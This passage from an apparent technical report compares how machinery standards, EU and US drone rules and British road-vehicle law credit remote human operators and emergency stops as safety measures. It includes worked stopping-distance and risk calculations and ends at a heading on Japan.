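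Wrongly telling a car to go is also more serious than wrongly telling it to stay behind a parked bus, because it may send the car towards a child rather than delay a trip. A developer can therefore make it harder for an agent to tell a car to go than to tell it to stay. It could split the Austin question in two and ask for a second opinion before any car passes a possible school bus. If two agents each err 2 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, both err in 0.04 percent of cases. The real figure would be higher, because both would be looking at the same images.

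It could also delay the question for school buses. A bus usually picks up its passengers quickly, so if the car waited two minutes before sending the question, most buses would have left. Agents would then deal mainly with parked buses, for which "No" is usually the right answer. The delay wouldn't suit every question, since a car stopped on a tram line can't wait two minutes.

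## Remote emergency stops in machinery and robot standards

A stop command is the simplest thing a remote operator can send. It doesn't require anyone to interpret a question correctly, and in the Cruise crash it was the only remote intervention that might have kept the car from dragging the pedestrian. Factory machines have had stop buttons for decades, but under the standards for them, these buttons count for much less as a risk control than one might expect.

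### Why an emergency stop is only a backup

ISO 13850 sets out the design rules for emergency stops (ISO, 2015). A person starts an emergency stop with a single action, such as hitting a button, to avert a hazard or reduce one that already exists. The function must be available at all times and override everything else the machine is doing. The machine then stays stopped until somebody deliberately resets it, and the reset alone must not restart it.

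ISO 13850 classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers from using it as a substitute for guards and other safeguards. The first edition (ISO, 1996) had already described it as a backup.

The rule makes sense on a factory floor because a fence keeps everyone out, including people nobody has noticed. An emergency stop helps only after someone has seen the danger, understood it and reached the button, and by then the machine may already have caught someone's sleeve.

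The rule against using an emergency stop as a substitute for a safeguard means that a safety case can't offset weaker sensors with a remote operator, though layer of protection analysis, a method used in process plants, would allow it. Suppose people step in front of a warehouse robot 100 times a year. Good sensors miss one of them, cheaper sensors miss two, and a remote operator with a stop button catches half of whatever the sensors miss. The cheaper sensors plus the operator leave one accident a year, the same as the good sensors alone, so layer of protection analysis would rate the two designs as equal. The rule still forbids a developer from choosing the cheaper sensors because an operator is watching, since the stop button would then be replacing a safeguard.

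The developer can still fit the good sensors and add the operator, which leaves one accident every two years. ISO 13850 doesn't prevent a safety case from crediting the operator with that improvement, but the robot is already acceptable without the credit.

### What a performance level measures

Manufacturers often advertise a remote stop by its performance level, a rating from a to e under ISO 13849-1. IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 3 for the same purpose. Both ratings limit a safety function's rate of dangerous failures per hour of operation. They cover the button, the electronics and the output that stops the machine, but not the person who has to press the button.

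This table combines the circuit with an operator who fails to press the button in time on one occasion in ten, the figure that process plants usually assume. It takes the worst circuit that each rating allows and assumes a test once a year:

| Circuit's rating | Dangerous failures per million hours | Circuit fails when needed | Stop fails, including the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level c | 3 | 1.3% | 11.2% |
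| Level d (SIL 2) | 1 | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| Level e (SIL 3) | 0.1 | 0.04% | 10.0% |

Going from level c to level e makes the circuit 30 times as reliable but barely changes the total. If the operator missed one occasion in 20 instead, the total would fall to about 6 percent even with the level c circuit. A safety case that cites "performance level e" as evidence for a remote stop has therefore shown only that the circuit is reliable, which is easier than showing that the operator will respond.

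### A wireless stop, step by step

A wireless stop has to work even when the radio link doesn't. IEC (2017) covers this in IEC 62745, the standard for wireless operator controls on machines:

1. The operator's station keeps sending short messages to the machine. Each contains an address code, the operator's commands and a code for detecting errors. When the operator isn't commanding anything, "neutral" messages keep the connection alive.
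2. A receiver on the machine checks the address and the error code. If both are right, the message counts as a valid signal.
3. When the operator presses stop, the station sends a stop signal. This is an *active stop*.
4. If no valid signal arrives for a set time, the timeout, the receiver stops the machine by itself. This is a *passive stop*, and a flat battery or radio interference can cause one.
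5. When the link returns, the machine stays still. The receiver first needs a neutral message, and the operator then has to do something deliberate, such as releasing a control and pressing it again.

Step 4 is clever because losing the signal has the same effect as a stop command. A broken link prevents a remote assistant from answering a question, but here it only delays the stop by the length of the timeout. The design works as long as stopping is safe, which isn't always true for a vehicle in traffic.

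IEC (2025) has drafted a second edition, and voting on it closed in February 2026. The draft makes the automatic stop compulsory, sets a minimum rating of performance level c or SIL 1, and requires a design that tolerates a single fault. According to the draft, a wireless emergency stop can't be a machine's only emergency stop.

The receiver must also reject corrupted messages, since accepting one could move the machine. IEC 62745's basic limit is that fewer than one corrupted message in 100 million may pass the check undetected, on a link that garbles one bit in a thousand. If a station sends 20 messages a second, or 72,000 an hour, the receiver could still accept a corrupted one about every 58 days. For safety functions, undetected errors may therefore account for no more than 1 percent of the permitted failure rate. At performance level d, with 20 messages a second, that means fewer than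 about 1.4 undetected errors per 10 trillion messages.

A longer timeout causes fewer unnecessary stops but lets the machine travel further after the link has failed. Suppose the link loses one message in ten at random. With a timeout of 0.2 seconds, four losses in a row stop the machine, which happens about six times an hour. With 0.5 seconds, it takes ten losses in a row, which happens about once in 18 years. Real losses come in clusters, so the second figure is too optimistic, but the example shows why engineers are tempted to lengthen the timeout.

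How the machine then stops depends on its stop category under IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The motor manufacturer JVL reproduces the definitions in a manual:

- **Category 0** removes power from the motors at once. The machine coasts or drops unless brakes hold it.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on for a controlled stop and then removes it.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

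An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. *E-Stop*, by the sensor manufacturer Leuze, explains that a machine can remove power from its motors without switching off completely, since the drive's controller can stay powered once movement has safely stopped.

### How far the machine travels

Here is an invented driverless truck in a warehouse. It moves at 2 m/s, a fast walk, and brakes at 1 m/s². The distance it needs is:

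distance = speed × total delay + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

A worker steps into the truck's path. In the second column, the link fails just as the operator presses the button, so the truck stops only when a 0.5-second timeout runs out.

| | Remote stop, link works | Remote stop, link fails | Sensor on the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video delay | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | none |
| Reaction or detection | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 0.1 s |
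| Command or timeout | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | none |
| Brakes engage | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Travel before braking | 4.2 m | 5.0 m | 0.6 m |
| Travel while braking | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| **Total** | **6.2 m** | **7.0 m** | **2.6 m** |

If the worker is 4 metres away, the sensor prevents the collision but the remote operator can't, even when the link works. The comparison also favours the operator by assuming they are already watching this truck and react in 1.5 seconds. Halving the truck's speed would cut the worst-case stopping distance from 7 metres to 3, a bigger improvement than any change to the radio.

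### Robot arms and driverless trucks

Standards for particular machines rely mainly on automatic stops. ISO 10218, whose third edition ISO (2025) published in February, covers industrial robots, typically arms in a fenced cell. ABB's *Product manual* for a robot controller shows the usual arrangement. Sensors that detect a person trigger a *protective stop*, which the manual describes as safeguarding, and the emergency stop is separate. A safety case can credit the protective stop with keeping people away from a moving arm because it does not depend on anyone noticing anything.

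IEC lists the European version of ISO 10218-1 among the standards that refer to IEC 62745, so the rules for wireless stops also matter for robot arms. ISO warned in 1996 that people may confuse active and inactive stop devices when a portable control unit can be unplugged. The same confusion could arise in a control room if an on-screen stop button still looks active after the operator's session has moved to another robot.

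ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks and relies on devices that detect people in the truck's path. A remote stop can add to that protection, but as the truck in the example shows, it is a poor replacement for those devices.

### The supervisor in the EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), gives the remote human a legal role. It covers mobile robots and driverless trucks but not type-approved road vehicles or aircraft. Like ISO 13850, it makes the emergency stop a backup to other safeguards.

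The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that performs all its essential safety functions without the permanent interaction of an operator. Where relevant, such a machine needs a "supervisory function", through which a remote supervisor receives information and alerts. The supervisor can order the machine only to stop, start, or move to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

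Two other requirements weigh against counting the supervisor as a safeguard. The machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when carrying out a supervisor's order. Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must also work in an enclosed, protected zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both. A manufacturer can't use supervision as a reason to leave out the detection devices.

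The supervisor still has some safety role, since the machine must send an alert about dangerous or unforeseen situations that require intervention. But the regulation's section on the supervisory function sets no response time and no limit on the number of machines per supervisor. The regulation defines supervision as "non permanent", so an active supervisory function doesn't prove that anyone is watching the screen. Elsewhere, the regulation directs designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which is another reason not to base a safety case on constant vigilance.

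An awkwardly drafted sentence in the regulation allows the supervisor to act only when they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. This is a good condition for starting a machine, but read literally, it also forbids a supervisor from stopping a machine whose camera has failed, when a stop may be most useful. Designers would do better to apply the condition only to starting and moving the machine and to keep the stop available, since the regulation also requires that nothing impede the stopping of moving parts.

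The regulation requires machinery that a person drives by remote control to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives "within a specified time". This is the passive stop of IEC 62745, and the manufacturer has to choose and justify the time limit.

The regulation is due to apply from January 20, 2027. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that a correction moved the date from January 14, which some news reports still give. In CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), industry groups asked to delay only the cybersecurity provisions. The amendments IBF Solutions lists up to July 2026 include no such delay.

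The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the law treats AI in machines. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the requirements for high-risk AI, which could include a vision system that detects people, will move into the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028. These requirements cover human oversight, among other subjects, according to the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026). The rules for supervisors may therefore grow, although the department expects few current machines to count as high-risk.

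### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

A truck without power stands still. A walking humanoid without power falls over, because its motors have to keep correcting its balance. A rigid pole 1.7 metres tall that topples from upright hits the floor with its top moving at about 7 m/s:

speed = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7.1 m/s

A humanoid would crumple at the knees and hips, so its head might land more slowly, but the fall could still badly injure somebody beside it. The robot's walking speed hardly matters, because it could fall even if it was standing still when a remote operator pressed the emergency stop.

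This conflicts with two requirements in ISO 13850. An emergency stop must not create additional hazards, and the person at the button must not have to think about the consequences before pressing it. An operator who has to check whether a child is standing next to the robot must make a judgement from a video feed before sending the stop command, and that judgement can be wrong.

A category 0 stop is therefore a bad choice for most walking robots. In a category 1 stop, the robot could kneel or sit down before the power goes off, but this takes longer and depends on the balance software, which may be what has failed. A category 2 stop would leave the robot standing with its motors on, but it doesn't qualify as an emergency stop, and the robot may still move if it has to step sideways to keep its balance. No category is safe in every case, so designers also need measures that don't depend on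 the stop, such as keeping people out of the area where the robot could fall.

IEEE (2025) found that most existing standards assume robots that are fixed in place or stable without active control. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO noted that ISO 3691-4 excludes self-balancing robots and that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of robots moving around. According to *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, the companies that use two-legged robots currently bear the risk of injury and damage from falls.

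The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap for industrial robots that could become unstable without power. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication in about mid-2028. By June 2026, ISO had sent out a committee draft for consultation, an early stage at which the requirements can still change.

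The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not apply to a humanoid in a shop or a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by a human operator, including by remote control. A humanoid that walks by itself and has a remote stop button would be in scope, but the same robot would be out of scope if an operator alone controlled its speed and direction, even though losing power would create the same fall hazard.

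## Remote pilots in European and US drone rules

Machinery standards treat a remote person as a backup, but European drone rules let a company count some of its staff's actions as reducing risk. For example, a company can lower a flight's ground risk by one class if a crew watches the ground below the drone and steers it away from people.

The points come from the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed it, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted it for Europe. The current version, SORA 2.5, is in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). EASA's consolidated rulebook has included it since June 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ESA publishes new revision of its Easy Access Rules*. SORA applies to the "specific" category of flights, which lies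 between low-risk flights and those that need full certification, such as flights with passengers.

### The ten steps of SORA

SORA aims for fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the limit is one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly keep clear of each other by themselves, and one per billion where air traffic control separates them. A company works through ten steps:

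1. It describes the flight, including the route, the drone, the crew and the procedures.
2. It looks up the *ground risk class*, from 1 to 10, which depends on the drone's size and top speed and on the population density below.
3. It subtracts points for measures that protect people on the ground. One point stands for roughly a tenfold reduction in risk.
4. It finds the *air risk class*, from a (hardly any crewed aircraft) to d (many), based on the altitude, the type of airspace and whether there is an airport or a city.
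5. It can lower that class by planning around other traffic, such as by flying only at quiet times.
6. It chooses a *tactical mitigation*, which is a way of avoiding other aircraft during the flight.
7. It combines the two risk classes into a *specific assurance and integrity level* (SAIL), from I to VI.
8. It shows that a drone that escapes control is unlikely to reach crowded places nearby.
9. It meets 17 operational safety objectives, on subjects from maintenance to crew training. A higher SAIL makes them stricter.
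10. It compiles the evidence into a portfolio, which serves as the safety case.

In step 7, the final ground risk class and the remaining air risk class each set a minimum SAIL, and the flight gets the higher of the two:

| Minimum SAIL | Ground risk class | Air risk class |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 or 2 | a |
| II | 3 | b |
| III | 4 | – |
| IV | 5 | c |
| V | 6 | – |
| VI | 7 | d |

The SAIL reflects how often the company may lose control of a flight. The limit is about once in 1,000 flight hours at SAIL III and once in 10,000 at SAIL IV. At SAIL III, EASA assumes that technical faults cause 10 percent of these losses, which leaves 90 percent of the allowance for other causes, including crew mistakes.

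Every measure and objective gets two ratings. *Integrity* is how much it lowers the risk, and *assurance* is how well the company has proved this. At low assurance, the company generally only declares that the measure works. At medium assurance, it needs evidence, and at high assurance, the aviation authority or a body it designates checks the claim. The measure's overall *robustness* is the lower of the two ratings, so a measure with high integrity but low assurance has low robustness.

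### Where people earn credit

A crew earns one point for watching the ground if it observes most of the area the drone flies over, spots people there and changes the flight path to avoid them. A point represents a tenfold reduction, the same as process plants usually claim for an operator's response to an alarm, but it requires less proof. The company documents the procedure and declares that it works, and the authority can ask for evidence but doesn't have to.

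A parachute, or another device that makes a crash less deadly, can earn two points if it triggers automatically, but at most one if a pilot has to press a button. EASA notes that automatic triggering may be necessary when reaction time is critical or when nobody can tell from a distance that the drone needs its parachute.

A drone operation's air risk class falls by one, though never to class a, if the pilot or an observer always has the drone in sight and any observer can warn the pilot in real time. JARUS counted only observers standing beside the pilot. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) extends this to observers posted along the route.

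The same observers also count as the tactical mitigation in step 6, whatever the air risk class. A process plant couldn't credit one operator twice like this. The double credit is partly justified, because an observer can both tell the pilot to delay take-off and warn the pilot during the flight. But if haze hides an approaching aircraft, the observer fails at both.

Crew training and emergency procedures are among the 17 objectives that a company has to meet whatever else it does, so they don't earn any points. Training needs medium robustness at SAIL III and IV, and procedures need high robustness from SAIL III upwards. An older version of SORA treated an emergency response plan as a separate measure against ground risk, but version 2.5 moved it into the objective on procedures. This seems right, since a good plan for responding to accidents shouldn't allow a company to fly over more people.

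A pilot's reaction time also affects how much space a flight needs. Around the planned route, the company adds a margin in which the crew can still bring a straying drone back. In EASA's example, a multirotor drone flying at 10 m/s needs 22 metres:

7 m (position and map errors) + 10 m (reaction) + 5 m (stopping) = 22 m

The 10 metres are based on the pilot reacting in one second. That is plausible for someone with their hands on the controls but optimistic for someone supervising several drones. If the reaction took five seconds, the margin would have to be 62 metres. A company with evidence can use its own figure instead of one second, and an automatic boundary system may need less.

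### Avoiding other aircraft from a control room

If nobody has the drone in sight, the company needs a system to detect and avoid other aircraft. SORA's Annex D divides this job into five functions: detect the aircraft, decide what to do, send the command, carry it out, and keep checking the updated positions. Annex D isn't in EASA's list of changes in SORA 2.5, so the figures in the JARUS (2019) edition still appear to apply.

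The main requirement is a *risk ratio*, which is the number of collisions with the measure divided by the number without it. It therefore includes any collision that the avoidance manoeuvre itself causes. Class a has no required ratio. These are the requirements for the others:

| | Low (class b) | Medium (class c) | High (class d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk ratio | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Share of aircraft detected | About 50% | About 90% | Industry standard applies |
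| Pilot's time to decide | No figure | 5 s | Industry standard applies |
| Time from command to the drone's response | 5 s | 3 s | Industry standard applies |
| Loss of the avoidance function | Under 1 per 100 flight hours | Under 1 per 1,000 | Under 1 per 100,000 |
| Proof | Company's declaration | Evidence | Evidence that a third party has verified |

The ratios limit how often the pilot can fail. At the medium level, the system misses about 10 percent of aircraft. To keep the ratio at 0.33, the pilot, the link and the drone together can fail for about another 23 percent, so they have to succeed after about three-quarters of the system's warnings. At the low level, the system misses half of the aircraft, and the pilot, link and drone have to succeed after about two-thirds of warnings. Both calculations assume that the aircraft the system misses are no more likely to collide with the drone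 than those it detects.

The five-second limit on commands would be far too long for steering a car, but a pilot with a traffic display gets much earlier warning. Suppose a crewed aircraft approaches a hovering drone at 120 knots and the display raises the alarm at 3 nautical miles, the distance in JARUS's example. The aircraft will arrive in 90 seconds. The low level allows these delays, apart from the decision time, which comes from the medium level:

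| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Age of the position data | 10 s |
| Wait for the next update | 5 s |
| Pilot decides | 5 s |
| Command takes effect | 5 s |
| Drone descends to treetop height | 60 s |
| **Total** | **85 s** |

The drone is out of the way five seconds before the aircraft arrives. If the aircraft flies at 150 knots, it arrives after 72 seconds, while the drone is still descending. A drone that descends twice as fast would be out of the way in time, but eliminating the link delay alone would not be enough.

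### How well people avoid collisions by sight

Observers don't have to meet any of the figures in Annex D. The company has to document how observers will look for traffic, when the pilot should react and which phrases they will use, but it doesn't have to show a risk ratio. JARUS considers watching by eye generally sufficient, and aviation has long relied on pilots to see and avoid each other, but the company would have to prove the performance of a radar used for the same task.

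EASA says that an observer's warning should reach the pilot in less than 15 seconds, and that a company should assume observers can't detect aircraft more than 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) away. That distance varies with the weather, the size of the aircraft and how fast it is approaching.

An aircraft flying at 100 knots covers 2 nautical miles in 72 seconds. Suppose the warning takes the full 15 seconds, the decision and the command take 5 seconds each, and the drone needs 20 seconds to descend 100 metres. The total is 45 seconds, which is quick enough if the observer sees the aircraft at the maximum distance. If the observer first notices it at 1 nautical mile, only 36 seconds remain. The credit therefore depends on observers reliably spotting aircraft at least 1.25 nautical miles away. A company could test this by having a light aircraft fly past its observers at unexpected times.

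People also lose sight of the drone itself quite soon. Based on practical tests, EASA gives this limit for telling where a multirotor is and which way it is pointing:

distance in metres = 327 × drone's width in metres + 20

This is 347 metres for a drone 1 metre wide and 674 metres for one 2 metres wide. Those people knew where to look, so the distances probably overstate how far away the pilot of a passing aircraft could spot the drone.

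A display can show traffic much farther away, but its information may be out of date or incomplete. If the data is 15 seconds old, an aircraft flying at 120 knots is half a nautical mile from where the screen shows it. JARUS also points out that a system relying on transponders to find aircraft can't protect against an aircraft without one.

### A delivery flight with and without observers

Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels across 5 km of suburb with a multirotor drone that is 2 metres wide, weighs less than 25 kg and has a top speed of 30 m/s. The suburb has just under 5,000 people per square kilometre, and the airspace has an initial air risk class of c. Either the crew watches the ground while observers watch the sky, or a remote pilot relies on a traffic display.

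| | With ground watch and observers | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Starting ground risk class | 6 | 6 |
| Most people are indoors, and the drone is too light to break through a roof | −1 | −1 |
| Crew watches the ground | −1 | 0 |
| **Final ground risk class** | **4** | **5** |
| Starting air risk class | c | c |
| Observers watch the sky | One class lower | No change |
| **Remaining air risk class** | **b** | **c** |
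| **SAIL** | **III** | **IV** |
| Avoiding other aircraft | Observers, with no required risk ratio | Detection system and pilot, with a ratio of 0.33 or less |
| Highest rate of losing control | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours | About 1 in 10,000 flight hours |

The company gets the lower SAIL only if it uses both human measures. Ground class 4 with air class c is SAIL IV, and so is ground class 5 with air class b. If the company paid for observers without also watching the ground, it would still save the cost of a detection system, but the 17 objectives would be as strict as they are without observers.

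Going from SAIL III to SAIL IV makes 10 of those objectives stricter. These 10 cover the company's organisation, the drone's design, the radio link, outside services, the displays and protection against human error. The requirements for training, procedures, teamwork and fitness for duty stay the same. EASA also has to verify the design at SAIL IV, whereas a statement from the designer can be enough at SAIL III. A company that stops using the ground watch and observers therefore mainly needs a drone that meets stricter requirements.

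Using people for this is expensive. Somebody has to be within 674 metres of the drone at all times, so a 5 km route needs at least four people, and more if buildings block the view. All of them would be needed for a flight that lasts about four minutes at 20 m/s. They can't watch the sky and the ground at the same time, so the company might also need a camera on the drone to monitor the ground. This may be reasonable for inspecting one bridge, but a company that makes hundreds of deliveries a day would probably prefer to meet the SAIL IV requirements.

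### US waivers and Part 108

In the United States, companies have mostly had to make this kind of argument one operation at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally requires someone to keep a small drone in sight. A company that wants to fly farther can apply for a waiver and explain why its safeguards are enough, which lets the FAA consider the particular route, drone and crew. But without a scale like SORA's, a company can't easily tell in advance how much an observer or a traffic display will help its application.

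The FAA proposed Part 108 in August 2025. It would replace case-by-case waivers with general rules for routine flights beyond visual line of sight, and move from having a pilot for each aircraft towards having people supervise largely automated flights. The final rule is due by December 7, 2026, and the White House's regulatory review office has had it since July 10 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA had not issued it by December 3.

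When one person supervises several drones, it matters a good deal whether the drones can avoid other aircraft by themselves. If they can't, and two of them receive traffic warnings at the same time, a supervisor who needs five seconds per decision takes ten seconds to decide for both, twice what Annex D allows at the medium level. A drone that depends on its supervisor to avoid traffic also loses that protection when the link drops. If the drones avoid traffic by themselves, the supervisor gets no credit for avoiding it, but the safety case doesn't need any. SORA already allows this, since JARUS accepts detection systems with no human involvement.

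Under the proposal, the pilot of a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position electronically would have to give way to a drone in some circumstances. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, and for flights in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C) or over the most densely populated areas. In January 2026, the FAA reopened public comments specifically on right of way and electronic broadcasting. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

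The safety problem with this provision is that a pilot can't give way to a drone they haven't seen. Even a pilot who spotted a 1-metre drone at 347 metres, EASA's limit for someone on the ground, would reach it in less than seven seconds at 100 knots. The provision may give aircraft owners a reason to install a broadcasting device, which would let drones detect them. That might lower the risk over several years, but it doesn't help on a flight where the other aircraft has no device.

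The share of aircraft that broadcast can decide whether a drone's avoidance system is good enough. Suppose a drone avoids 95 percent of possible collisions with aircraft that broadcast their position and none with the others, whose pilots never see it:

| Aircraft that broadcast | Risk ratio | SORA level it would meet |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.43 | Low |
| 80% | 0.24 | Medium |
| 95% | 0.10 | High |

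The drone and its supervisor are the same in all three rows. A US safety case should therefore use the share of aircraft on its own routes that broadcast, and shouldn't claim that a collision is less likely just because the other pilot has a legal duty to give way.

### What other robots could borrow

Developers of robotaxis and other robots could borrow the way Annex D defines credit, though not its numbers. It names a function, sets a performance figure and states how much proof the company needs. A robotaxi developer could describe its remote operators in the same way. These figures are invented:

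| Function | Performance | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Get a stopped car off a tram line | Within one minute in 90% of cases, including network failures | Logs that an outside body has checked |
| Call an ambulance after a collision | Within one minute in 99% of cases | Records of unannounced drills |
| Stop a car that hasn't recognised a hazard | No credit, because nobody is watching continuously | None needed |

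This would prevent a developer from using evidence about one function to claim credit for another. Good ambulance calls, for example, would not show how quickly cars leave tram lines. SORA's rule about the lower rating would also be useful, because if the developer reported a 99 percent success rate on tram lines but offered only its own declaration as proof, the credit would still be low.

Robot developers shouldn't follow SORA in crediting the same person twice for noticing the same danger, or in exempting people from performance figures that a machine would have to meet.

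Some of the evidence used in SORA also depends on the crew. To show that a drone's displays are good enough for SAIL III, a designer can use 3,000 hours of test flights. If the drone flies those hours without a loss of control, the designer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of such losses is below one in 1,000 hours. But EASA accepts the hours only if the crews had the training and followed the procedures that the company will use in service. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi developer couldn't use a year of data collected with one agent for every 20 cars to support a service with one for every 40.

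## Remote operators in British, Japanese and other road-vehicle law

Japan and Germany require a company to provide a supervisor for its driverless vehicles, and Britain plans to license operators for them, but none of the three quantifies the harm that these people prevent. Road-vehicle law has no equivalent of the scale on which a drone company earns points when a crew watches the ground below.

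### Britain's self-driving test

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle that passes a "self-driving test". To pass, the vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally in the places and circumstances that the authorisation lists. It travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving.

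A robotaxi therefore fails the test if it is safe only because somebody in a control room is ready to press a stop button. A company can still employ remote assistants, because a person who waits for help requests from the car isn't monitoring it in this sense.

The Act's definition sets no time limit for "immediate". An assistant is clearly permitted to move a car off a tram line after the car requests help. It is less clear whether staff may watch the whole fleet for stranded cars and move them within a minute. A company planning to do this should ask the regulator before writing the safety case.

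Two kinds of company share responsibility for a driverless car. The *authorised self-driving entity* must make sure the car continues to pass the test. For journeys with nobody in charge inside the car, the government can also license an organisation as a *no-user-in-charge operator*, which would have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The Act's sections on this licence set no response time or limit on the number of cars per person, leaving such details to later regulations.

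The Act would also make it easier to find out what remote staff did. The government can require either company to take all reasonable steps to make a current or former worker available for an interview, by video if necessary, even if that person has no other connection with the UK. The lawyers who investigated the Cruise dragging crash had no such power, and they never questioned two of the remote operators involved.

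### When a remote person counts as a driver

*Remote driving* (2023) is advice to the government from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. It defines a driver as anyone who steers, brakes or accelerates, or who monitors the vehicle with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention. Under this definition, a remote person who watches the road and brakes in an emergency is driving, even if software steers the car.

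BSI (2023) likewise excludes fallback and immediate safety-critical interventions from its definition of remote assistance. But it includes supporting safety and comfort as well as continuing the trip, whereas J3016's definition mentions only the trip. The British wording therefore allows remote assistants a safety role when danger develops slowly.

These definitions sensibly prevent companies from passing off a supervised car as a self-driving one, but they also give companies a reason not to add a supervisor who might prevent a few collisions. Suppose a company's car could pass the self-driving test, but the company wants somebody to watch it with a stop button for the first few months. On a literal reading of the Act, the car isn't travelling autonomously while that person is watching, and by the Law Commission's definition the person is a driver.

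In 2023, British law didn't require a driver to be in the vehicle, and it didn't clearly stop a company from opening a remote driving centre. The Law Commission recommended a ban on remote driving beyond line of sight unless a safety driver is in the vehicle. A company could get an exemption by submitting a safety case and obtaining a *vehicle special order*, which permits a vehicle that doesn't meet some of the usual rules. In the longer term, the Commission wanted companies that employ remote drivers to need a licence. The Commission would also prohibit remote driving from abroad until international agreements exist, because British authorities would find it hard to enforce the law there. An assistant in another country who only gives advice would not be a driver under the Commission's definition.

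The Commission also proposed a legal defence for remote drivers who behave as a competent and careful driver would in the same circumstances. The company would be responsible for a lost connection, a broken sensor or a badly designed workstation. This division of responsibility fits how remote intervention fails, since the operator's judgement is only one of the six steps that have to work.

### Pilots, permits and draft safety principles

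The full Act should come into force from late 2027, according to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026). Until then, companies can apply to run driverless pilots, mostly under older laws. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) explains that a successful applicant receives a vehicle special order and has the car listed as self-driving. The department expects applicants to need an exemption from the rule against leaving a vehicle unattended, so control room staff evidently don't count as attending the car.

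A passenger service also needs a permit, under a part of the Act that took effect early, on May 15, 2026. Permits can last up to five years, but the first pilot permits will run for about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026). Before granting a permit, the government's agency consults the emergency services that the robotaxis would substantially affect.

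The transport secretary can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. The draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published for consultation in June, contains ten principles about the vehicle, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and responding safely to emergency services. The department left out a principle on driving without human monitoring because it considers this implicit in the rest, and it leaves problems during a journey to be covered by the operator's licence.

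The draft sets the standard at the level of a careful and competent human driver. It gives no numerical target, partly because early services will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Such results are even harder to get for remote assistants, who can prevent only a fraction of an already small number of collisions.

The rules for operator licences are at an earlier stage. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* asked for evidence on them, and replies were due by March 5, 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

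### What British reviewers ask about remote staff

Reviewers of a pilot application assess the vehicle and the remote staff under separate headings. They use the safety case to check that the ADS can perform the whole driving task without anyone controlling or monitoring it. They also audit the company's processes and run some of their own tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation.

The remote staff come under the requirements for the operator. Reviewers read the company's procedures first and then visit to see whether staff follow them. Put as questions, the main points in the Department for Transport's guidance are these:

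- Do the remote assistants give only advice?
- How much support does each kind of problem need, and has the company validated its plans for responding?
- What are the delay, bandwidth and coverage of the connection, and what happens if remote help fails?
- Has the company tested the assistance system as a whole?
- Can an assistant override a safety system or influence the vehicle's path, and has the company checked that person's background accordingly?
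- What training do assistants receive, how does the company manage their hours and fatigue, and may they work from home?
- Can the control centre cope with a power failure, bad weather or a fire?

A reviewer who asked these questions would find many of the weaknesses that matter in practice. Asking about bandwidth and coverage, for example, would tell them more than Senator Markey learned from the developers' median delays. But the guidance has no specific question about how many cars can get an answer at the same time, which was the problem in San Francisco, or about how often a car fails to detect that it needs help.

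The guidance also has no question about how many collisions the assistants prevent. A company could answer every question well without claiming any safety credit for its assistants. If a company did want to claim credit, the guidance gives no method for calculating it and sets no minimum success rate.

The reports that companies must file during a pilot could eventually help. A permit holder must report collisions, and dangerous events that could reasonably have led to one, within 24 hours. Failure to reach a minimal risk condition is listed as a non-critical incident, which has no fixed reporting deadline. That is reasonable for a car that stops awkwardly on an empty street, but a car stuck on a tram line should also count as a dangerous event. If companies apply the categories differently, their figures won't be comparable.

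### Japan's Level 4 permit

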